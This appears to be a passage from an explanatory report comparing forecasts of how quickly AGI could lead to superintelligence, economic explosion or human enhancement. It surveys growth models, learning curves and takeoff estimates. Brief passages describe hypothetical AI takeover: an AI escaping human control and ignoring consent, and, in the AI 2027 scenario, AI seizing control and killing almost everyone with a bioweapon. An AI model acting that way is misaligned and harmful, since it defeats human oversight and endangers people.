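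Molecular machinery might also help with emulation by reading a brain from the inside without destroying it. Binder doubts this would work, because the machines would have to get millions of billions of bytes out of living tissue without damaging it, though he says he hasn't looked into the question closely.

### How short could a trial of ageing be?

Enrolling more volunteers can partly make up for a shorter trial. Suppose 2 percent of untreated people in their early seventies die each year, and a new treatment halves that rate. Researchers would need to see about 90 deaths to detect the difference reliably. If half the volunteers received the treatment, the trial would need 6,000 people to reach that number in a year, or 72,000 to reach it in a month. Pfizer and BioNTech showed that this approach works with their Covid vaccine trial, which enrolled about 43,000 people from late July 2020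 and had a clear answer by the middle of November.

The arithmetic holds only if the benefit is large and starts at once. A trial of a drug that slows ageing slightly would need much longer to show an effect. The proposed TAME trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. A side effect that takes ten years to appear would also be missed in a one-month trial, however many volunteers took part.

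Doctors could save time by measuring something that changes sooner than the death rate, such as chemical marks of age in the blood. A similar shortcut failed badly in the late 1980s, when a trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The patients' heartbeats improved, but more of the treated patients died. A superintelligence might know which signs to trust, but its model of ageing would need to be checked against data from people who had aged.

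How long it takes to confirm that a treatment works depends on which capacity it improves. Researchers could confirm in an afternoon that someone can hold their breath for four hours, and within weeks that someone has a vastly better memory. A lifespan of 150 years would still take decades to confirm. A forecaster who expects enhanced people within a few years of AGI should probably base that forecast on cognition or physical endurance, or accept a predicted lifespan as sufficient.

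### Consent

A first volunteer for emulation might be easy to find, perhaps among the dying. But slicing the brain kills the person, and many people wouldn't accept a copy as a continuation of themselves. For treatments that leave the body alive, Covid vaccination is a rough guide to how fast people could adopt them. About a year after the first approvals, more than half the world's population had received at least one dose. But the vaccine was a cheap injection that governments pushed hard during an emergency. People would probably be slower to accept a trillion machines in their blood, or a change to their emotions.

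Consent also limits the trials. Seventy-two thousand people would have to accept a treatment with unknown long-term effects, and healthy people have more to lose than patients with a fatal disease. An authoritarian government, or an AI that had escaped human control, could move faster by ignoring consent. Forecasts that allow for consent therefore depend on people still being able to refuse.

### Technology near its physical limits

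Computer chips are one of the few technologies whose distance from their physical limit has been calculated. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, from which Davidson and colleagues estimate that ordinary computing could reach about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. That is a three-million-fold gap, or between 21 and 22 doublings. Closing it would take 43 years at one doubling every two years, or a little over four years at ten times that pace. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. No comparable figure exists for medicine or for manufacturing as a whole, so nobody can put a reliable date on this test.

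For energy, the limit most often discussed is the Sun's whole output. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how long it would take to capture it by dismantling Mercury and turning the planet into a swarm of solar collectors. They assume that:

1. the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful energy;
2. the work starts with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury;
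3. a tenth of the energy lifts material into space, and the rest goes on processing or is lost;
4. turning material into working collectors takes five years;
5. half the planet's material is usable.

Each new collector sends back energy to lift more material. Power doesn't seem to grow for the first five years, then rises in steps that gradually smooth out. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. Because of the five-year delay, much of the swarm wouldn't be working until about year 36. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong guesses that the world could build the first square kilometre in 15 years if everyone wanted it.

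The five-year construction delay largely determines the result. By the paper's figures, a square metre of collector supplies enough energy each year to lift the material for about 135 more square metres. The earlier equation for construction delays gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months. With a one-year delay, the doubling time would fall to ten weeks, and the whole job would take about nine years.

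Dismantling Mercury that quickly looks unrealistic because of the heat involved. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about cooling the core, but a rough calculation suggests a much wider problem. If just 1 percent of the energy for processing and losses became heat on the ground during the last four years of dismantling, the surface would have to reach roughly 3,200°C to radiate it away, which is above iron's boiling point of about 2,900°C. But capturing the sunlight may not require dismantling the planet so fast. Armstrong and Sandberg think iron is the most likely material, and an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick could enclose the Sun at Mercury's distance using only about 0.1 percent of Mercury's mass, plus supports.

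Their paper was about why we see no aliens, and they treated self-copying machines and AI as plausible over the next few millennia. The 31 years start once the machines exist. The swarm also wouldn't show that technology in general was close to its limits, since a civilisation could surround the Sun with iron mirrors made by bulk methods.

### What each forecast puts a date on

Few of the forecasts set out earlier name a test, but most come closer to one than to the others.

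| Forecast | What the date refers to | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom: possibly days or less | Superintelligence | Machines do most of the thinking |
| 80,000 Hours' fast camp: 3 to 12 months | An intelligence explosion | Machines do most of the thinking |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: under 10 years | A century of technical progress | Part of the way to physical limits |
| Amodei: 5 to 10 years | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | People themselves are changed |
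| Narayanan and Kapoor: decades | Large economic and social effects | None, though changed people would presumably come later |

Even the closest match is loose, because one superintelligence could outthink everyone without doing most of the world's thinking, and Yudkowsky would count its molecular technology as the real turning point. But the table resolves some apparent contradictions. For example, someone could consistently expect superintelligence within a year of AGI, a major life-extension treatment within ten years, and use of that treatment by most people only after thirty.

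Researchers still disagree about who would be in charge. If Yudkowsky is right, an uncontrolled AI with its own molecular machinery would have no reason to wait for trials or consent, and there might be no ordinary people left to become post-human. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In their view, the slowest steps are ones people would insist on.

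## What past rates of growth and technical change suggest

Growth in world output has sped up over most of the past twelve thousand years, and some forecasters take this as a sign that another acceleration is likely. But growth has not sped up since about 1960, and most technologies improve gradually. No past economy could manufacture workers, as an economy with AGI could, so the past is a useful guide to the years after AGI only where the same causes would still operate.

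### How larger populations sped up growth

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of the exact day seems to have been a joke. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. According to Open Philanthropy, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

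The curve had fitted the past well, though, and the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A new idea can help everyone at once, so a larger population makes more discoveries and everybody benefits from each one. For most of history, people also lived close to subsistence, and better farming led to more surviving children instead of higher incomes. If every person is equally likely to invent something, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population, and so does the population itself:

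growth rate of population = constant × population

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, which makes its growth hyperbolic.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa ranked first, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This supports his explanation, but the comparison covers only a handful of places, which also differed in their crops and animals.

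The loop in which more output supported more people, who then invented more, weakened in the twentieth century because richer families had fewer children. AGI could restore it, since companies could spend extra output on chips and robots that invent and work as people do. This is the best reason to think that the long history of acceleration bears on the years after AGI. But that history is little help in estimating how fast the restored loop would run, because a person takes about twenty years to grow up, while copying an AI takes minutes.

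### A model that reaches infinity in 2047

Total output is a better measure than population now that incomes have risen. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits one equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Informally, it is:

growth rate = *s* × (world output)^*B* + δ + random shock

Here *s* reflects how much output people reinvest, δ covers wear and loss, and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The series starts at $1.6 billion (four million people at $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each time output doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46 percent and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last.

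The random term stands for events such as plagues and wars. A shock has lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly. In twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE.

Starting from the economy of 2019, the median simulation reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The model puts the chance that no explosion ever happens at about 1 in 10^69. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could collapse as well as boom, not as a literal forecast. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, the explosion turns into a crash.

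The model has overestimated recent growth. Its central curve implies that the world economy should have grown by more than 6 percent a year in 2019, but growth had averaged about 3.7 percent since 2000. With data only up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. The model also underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy's summary of the work compares output at each date with what the model predicts from earlier data alone. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was well above the predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were below them.

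Even taken at face value, the model doesn't predict a transition within months. On its central curve, growth reaches 30 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, about seven years before the curve goes to infinity. But that interval is based on a history in which people did all the inventing, so it is a weak guide to how quickly growth would accelerate with AI.

### Hanson's eras

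Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with abrupt changes between them. His blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives doubling times for three eras. The table projects a fourth by applying each of the past two speed-ups again.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250-fold |
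| Industry | 15 years | 67-fold |
| Next era, with the smaller speed-up | 12 weeks | 67-fold |
| Next era, with the larger speed-up | 3 weeks | 250-fold |

At these rates, a thousandfold increase would take between seven months and a little over two years. Hanson expects the economy to be doubling at least monthly within five years of the change starting. He also expects the new era to last only about a year before something else replaces it, because past eras each contained a similar number of doublings.

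Hanson also proposes a cause. He estimates that factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, but says machines are of little use without people to run them. If factories could make substitutes for nearly all workers, the whole economy could grow as fast as the factories. This explanation matters more than the ratios because it explains why the next era would begin with AGI. But Binder's estimate of about a year per doubling with today's methods suggests that factories would grow more slowly than Hanson says, unless technology also gets much better.

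The original analysis, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), is more elaborate and gives even shorter times. In his preferred version, the industrial era's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, which the world is still approaching, and the next era's is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. As a check, he refitted a simpler version to data from before 1900. It predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and output actually rose 37-fold. That is impressive, but the industrial era had already begun by 1900, so the check tests whether the model can follow an era that is under way, not whether it can predict a new one.

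### Few eras and poor data

Three eras give only two speed-ups, which are too few to establish a pattern. Hanson sometimes adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier era, but he admits that brain size isn't comparable with economic output. His dates for the next change also vary widely. Two of the estimates from his preferred model were 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000, and others ranged from 2067 to 2120. In the abstract of a later version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

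The same model puts the midpoint of the economy's slow shift to industry around 2020 and implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year at that time. Actual growth was closer to 3 percent. Economic history also may not divide into separate eras of growth. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, points out that growth has clearly been much faster since the Industrial Revolution, but that this could reflect either continuous acceleration or the start of a new kind of growth.

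Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so both models rely on rough population estimates and the assumption that people lived near subsistence. The historians who compiled the most widely used population figures acknowledged that they occasionally guessed.

These errors hardly affect the date of 2047. When Roodman raised and lowered the oldest figures almost threefold, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The errors are a bigger problem for Hanson, who uses an estimate that half a million people were alive about 750,000 years ago. Roodman found an apparent mistake in that estimate. The area and population density in the original study imply nearly ten million people. That would be more than were alive at the start of farming, so the foraging era would show no steady growth.

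### Why growth stopped accelerating

American income per person has grown an average of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. One explanation is that people stopped having more children as their incomes rose, which broke Kremer's loop. Another is that ideas became harder to find. AGI would largely remove the first obstacle, but ideas would still get harder to find.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict an explosion once machines can replace labour very effectively. The machines' output then pays for more machines. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result depends on a "knife-edge" assumption. If output is proportional to the stock of machines raised to the power α, growth continues at a steady rate when α is exactly 1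 but slows when α is even slightly lower.

The objection holds in the long run but matters much less in the first few years. If α is 0.9 and technology never improves, the growth rate falls by about 7 percent each time the stock of machines doubles. After ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, the economy would still be growing at half its original rate.

Improving technology could more than make up for this. In Roodman's model, suppose natural resources are fixed and account for a tenth of production, while everything else, including labour, can expand through reinvestment. Growth then speeds up unless each doubling of technology cuts the return on research spending by a factor of more than 512. Roodman estimates the actual factor at about eight, using American data since 1930. This is far below 512, but the result assumes that labour can expand with output, which would not hold if people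 still had to do some essential tasks.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a change had already begun. He starts from a model in which information technology gets steadily better at replacing labour. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant and the technology improves by 10 percent a year. Growth accelerates slowly at first and becomes explosive after about 70 years. He defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year, and derives six signs that should appear beforehand. The table gives his results for the United States, using data up to about 2015.

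| Expected sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Passed, but about a century away |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Failed |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Passed, but more than a century away |
| Productivity is rising quickly outside the computer industry, where official figures might have missed it | Failed |

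Productivity growth failed most clearly. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged only about 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts the unclear result as a failure too, for a total of four failures out of six.

More recent evidence is mixed. In February, Fortune (2026) reported claims of a revival in American productivity and quoted an economist who noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* is more sceptical, reporting that the share of working hours involving generative AI rose only from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025, before the most capable agents were available. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now monitors Nordhaus's six signs and warns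 that they could appear without an explosion following.

The failed tests are good evidence that no economic explosion was under way by 2015, but only weak evidence of how fast a transition would be after AGI, because in Nordhaus's model machines replace labour gradually and never make new workers. If people remain essential until AI can do nearly everything, the signs might barely change until shortly before AGI, then change quickly.

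### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 37 technological trends. In results published in 2020, it reported ten clear cases of a jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate.

| Event | Date | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BCE | Height of buildings |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships |
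| Two Atlantic telegraph cables | 1858 and 1866 | Speed of messages across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram |
| First intercontinental missile | 1958 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic |
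| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Temperature at which superconductors work |

Large jumps therefore do happen, but they are uncommon. They are probably rarer than these results suggest, because AI Impacts chose some of the trends after people had proposed them as likely examples of such jumps. A few of the jumps came from a new physical principle, as molecular manufacturing would.

A jump in one measurement does not always bring rapid change elsewhere. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money, and nobody built a longer ship until 1899. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks. The atomic bomb released several thousand times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but it came more than six years after the discovery of fission and required an enormous industrial effort. It was also so expensive that AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

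A rapid transition wouldn't require jumps of this kind. AI Impacts measured progress per calendar year, when humans were doing the research. If AI made research a hundred times as fast, a century of ordinary progress would take a year, even if every trend stayed smooth.

### Learning curves

A learning curve describes how costs fall as an industry gains experience. The engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the total number ever built doubled. The general formula is:

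cost = cost of the first unit × (total number built)^(−*b*)

If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of total production, *b* is about 0.32. Suppose a solar panel costs $100 today and follows this curve. The table compares an industry that doubles its total production every three years with one that doubles it every three months.

| Doublings of total production | Cost of a panel | Slow industry | Fast industry |
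|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 3 years | 3 months |
| 5 | $33 | 15 years | 15 months |
| 10 | $11 | 30 years | 30 months |

If costs fall only because producers gain experience, an industrial explosion would compress decades of cost reductions into a few years. But costs might fall partly because other fields make discoveries over time that the industry can use, in which case building faster would lower costs less.

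Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared such rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using the cost and production histories of 62 technologies. Wright's rule predicted costs best, but a version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. Production had grown roughly exponentially in most of these industries, so the two rules made almost the same predictions. Their predictions would differ greatly if production suddenly began to double every three months.

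The Second World War is a better test, because governments raised production for military reasons, not because prices had fallen. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to lower costs in American war production. If the same were true of the solar panel, ten rapid doublings would cut its cost to about $33 instead of $11. That would still be a large saving, but the war is only one case, and people did the learning. AI might learn more from each panel, or it might not have enough time to see how the panels wear.

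Even steady trends are hard to forecast far ahead. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond treated the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk with a trend, meaning that every year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock that never fades. The uncertainty in a simple version of their model grows as follows:

typical error = *K* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

The error is measured in the logarithm of the cost, *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of years of past data. Suppose a $100 product has been getting 10 percent cheaper each year for twenty years, with typical shocks of 15 percent. The central forecast for ten years ahead is $35, but there is about a one in three chance that the cost will be below $20 or above $62. The method assumes that the trend continues, so it can't predict how AGI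 would change it.

### Research that yields less each year

Steady progress can require a growing number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing an industry's rate of improvement by the number of researchers it employs. Keeping Moore's law going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

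An explosion is still possible when research productivity is falling, provided technology improves fast enough relative to the fall. The number of components on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity in the industry fell by about 7 percent. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, those figures would give returns of about 5 in the earlier model of self-improving software, far above the threshold of 1. The same calculation for the American economy as a whole gives about 0.3. Returns that low would rule out an explosion driven only by a fixed stock of machines getting better at research, but not one in which rising output also paid for more machines.

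The same figures can help check MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade. If research productivity halves every 13 years, it falls about 200-fold over a century of steady growth. Making that progress ten times as fast would take about 2,000 times today's research effort by the end of the decade. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example, the effort needed rises to slightly more than 10,000 times today's. That would use up the tenfold margin MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for slow experiments, but even their conservative forecast supplies about a thousand times that much. Falling research productivity is therefore a weak objection to their forecast, unless productivity fell because of a shortage of laboratories and test data that more researchers couldn't relieve.

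## What published forecasts say

Most published forecasts about advanced AI give a date for AGI, and those dates have moved much closer. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has shrunk from about fifty years to about five. But an arrival date doesn't show how long the transition afterwards would take.

Only a few forecasts cover the interval. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) contains the earliest detailed model. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the takeoff for their scenario *AI 2027* in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced that calculation with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), and Lifland gave his own estimate in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). AI Impacts has asked AI researchers related questions.

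| Forecast | Made | From | To | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Human-level AI | Machines vastly better at all professions | Survey | 10% within 2 years, 50% within 30 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | Economic model and judgement | Median 3 years |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Judgement | Under a year |
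| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Human research time divided by AI speed-up | Median about 1 year |
| Lifland, for AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Simulation and judgement | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Lifland, on AXRP | Published August 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Judgement | Median 2 years, 80th percentile about 10 |

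An automated coder could replace an AI company's whole programming staff. A superhuman coder matches the company's best programmer, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. Either could exist before AGI, because it might still be a poor scientist or lawyer. If one did, the intervals in the last three rows would begin before AGI, and the time from AGI to superintelligence would be shorter than those figures.

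### How the *AI 2027* calculation works

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into three steps. For each step, they estimate how long a fixed number of human researchers would need without AI's help or extra computing for training. They then divide each estimate by the speed-up that AI would provide.

| Step | People alone | AI speed-up during the step | Median time with AI |
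|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

In the first step, AI goes from matching the best programmers to matching the best researchers. Four years of human work would take nearly ten months if research stayed 5 times as fast throughout, and about two months at 25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the speed-up to rise from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, which gives about five months. They also allow a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, which lowers the median to about four months.

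The 19 years in the second step come from a rule about diminishing returns, under which equal jumps in ability require total effort to grow by the same proportion. Suppose AI matched a typical researcher at the company after 10 years' worth of work and the best one after 5 more, so that total effort grew by half. The next jump is twice as large by definition, so effort has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to 33.75, a difference of about 19 years. If the first jump had taken 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years for the second.

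The three medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole path is about thirteen months, because any step could take far longer than its median. Its 80 percent range runs from three months to more than seventy years. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated that the first step would take about half a year, and three of them estimated a year for the second.

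The evidence for the speed-up of 25 is weak. Kokotajlo and Lifland start with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have only a thirtieth as much computing for each hour of their own time. They estimate from informal polls, one with six respondents, that this would make progress 7 times as fast. They multiply by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best. They then roughly halve the result because copies of one AI would share its blind spots.

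The first method gives 26, and a second, which starts from a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, gives 24. Both use the same factor of 2.5, which Kokotajlo and Lifland derived from a survey of eight acquaintances, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside the result of a third method, 417, because it felt too high.

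Their calculation also assumes unusually high returns to research, about 4 by their own comparison, while Davidson's 2025 estimate was 1.2. They argue that Davidson mostly measures how much less computing a new method needs to match an old result. That doesn't show how much more computing the old method would need to match the new result, and sometimes no amount would be enough. They suggest that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This is a fair criticism of efficiency data, but it doesn't show that the right number is 4.

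### Sooner starts and slower takeoffs

The December 2025 model gives a slower takeoff. It focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Once AI writes all the code, a company is limited mainly by computing power for experiments, so further acceleration depends mostly on using that power better. In the *AI 2027* calculation, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before.

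The new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which partly offsets this. With Lifland's inputs, it still gives a 38 percent chance that getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take no longer than the old median of about a year.

Lifland then adjusts the model's output by judgement. He raises the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy, which nobody has modelled. Kokotajlo makes a similar adjustment, though he writes that he trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, because so few people have studied takeoff.

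On AXRP, Lifland warned that the gap between two median dates is not the median gap. His median dates were 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI that beats top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks, yet his median time between the two was only about 1.25 years. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

| Automated coder arrives | Expert-beating AI arrives | Gap |
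|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| 2032 | 2036 | 4 years |
| 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2032 and 2036, four years apart, but the median gap is one year. Subtracting one published date from another can therefore give a much slower takeoff than the forecaster expects.

During 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the start of takeoff earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought the dates slightly closer again. It also made takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI with each improved method. Omitting this time had been a serious flaw in a model that could produce takeoffs of a few months.

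Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, worried that the model might have missed other delays of this kind. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum gap of six months between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. In some simulations, he also capped this gap at two, five or ten years to allow for faster chip production. These limits are guesses, but they show how much the result depends on factors outside the model.

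The August revision also states that all its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out government intervention and deliberate pauses, so the real interval could be longer.

In November, the project published another update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references. The subtitle is about when an explosion would start, and an earlier start doesn't by itself mean a shorter takeoff.

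The date AGI arrives could still be related to how fast AI improves afterwards. In the December 2025 model, 17 percent of all simulations have doublings that speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The share is about twice as high among simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, since conditions that help AI automate research early also help it afterwards. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an earlier arrival means faster progress. If AGI came late, companies would have many more chips, and its first version might be so inefficient that large improvements were easy to find.

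METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the December model's complexity. That model has 33 adjustable inputs, and changing one of them could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland thinks the speed of takeoff depends most on how quickly research taste improves as AI gets more capable, and he said on AXRP that essentially nobody had studied this in public. By August, he had raised his estimate somewhat after seeing a forthcoming test from P-Zero Research.

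### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's model, published in June 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His three-year median therefore covers the approach to AGI, though people sometimes misquote it as a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence.

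The model calculates takeoff time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed for training, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If people did all the work and effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) each year, crossing that gap would take eight years.

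Modelling human investment more carefully raised this to twelve years. Davidson then let AI contribute to research and to the economy that pays for it, which cut the time to five years. He ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of 2.9 years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. His personal estimate had the same median, rounded to three years, but a wider range, from about four months to twenty years.

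Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. He reasoned that AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort made progress only four times as fast, as it would with the earlier value of λ = 0.6, efficiency would rise 16-fold in the first year, far less than the 10,000-fold gap he expected before AGI. His forecast therefore holds only if research effort increases much more, each improvement greatly speeds up the next, or the gap between AGI and superintelligence is smaller.

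Developers have since increased computing power and improved algorithms faster than Davidson expected. His median date for AGI was 2043, but AI Futures Project reports that with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which makes his date obsolete. The updated model is much less informative about what happens after AGI, which was never its main subject.

### Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

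The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. In 2016, it asked researchers what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 352 researchers responded, though not all of them got every question. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and a 50 percent chance within thirty. The median chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress, such as a tenfold one, was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty.

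Most AI researchers in 2016 thought a rapid takeoff was possible but unlikely. They answered before large language models existed, and many had probably never thought hard about the question. People who forecast takeoff for a living give higher estimates, but they are a small group who mostly took up the subject because they thought AI might advance quickly, which may partly explain the difference.

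In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the much larger survey of October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Some of these respondents considered the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of them gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. Their answers don't give a median estimate of how long the transition would take, because they were only judging the argument.

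Such answers can change a lot in a year. The same survey's median date for full automation of labour was 2116, based on 774 responses, and AI Impacts reports that this was 48 years earlier than the median from the year before.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate expert panel called LEAP, which considered several scenarios for the state of AI in 2030, including one with "rapid" progress. The average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this answer as an ordinary probability and later corrected the wording. The predicted share differs from a probability because someone could be certain of that share and give no chance to a majority choosing the scenario. The question also concerns progress up to 2030, whether or not AGI has arrived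 by then, so the answer isn't a forecast of what would follow AGI.

### After superintelligence

None of these forecasts covers the full path to a post-human state. The models stop at superintelligence or earlier, and the survey questions are about machine ability or the general pace of technology. None of them includes a date for a working molecular factory or for the enhancement of ordinary people.

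The story in *AI 2027* goes further than the calculation behind it. In Lifland's summary on AXRP, an intelligence explosion in 2027 leads to an industrial explosion in 2028, and by 2030 AI effectively controls everything. In one of the two endings, it then kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. That world would meet the first test of a post-human state, that machines do most of the thinking, about three years after the first superhuman coder.

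These later dates are much weaker evidence than the takeoff estimate. Lifland says the authors tried to make the main course of events as likely as possible, but had to fill in many individually improbable details. The closest thing to a forecast of changes in people themselves is Binder's estimate of 7 to 20 months for a first human brain emulation, assuming help from a superintelligence.

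## How to judge such forecasts, with a worked estimate

Nobody can yet score a forecast of the time from AGI to a post-human state, because that period hasn't begun. The closest substitutes are older forecasts about the same technologies, made for dates that have now passed.

### The track record

In 1986, Drexler expected molecular assemblers in about thirty years, but nobody has built one. One explanation is that his date assumed an effort like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which no government made. Private investors had little reason to fund the work themselves. It might have taken ten to twenty years, and the first assemblers would have helped rivals build better ones, so the original investors might never have recovered their money.

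Other critics blame the design, because small clusters of atoms shift between arrangements and stray gas spoils even a very good vacuum. If these critics are right, the missed date is also a reason to doubt forecasts that start from AGI.

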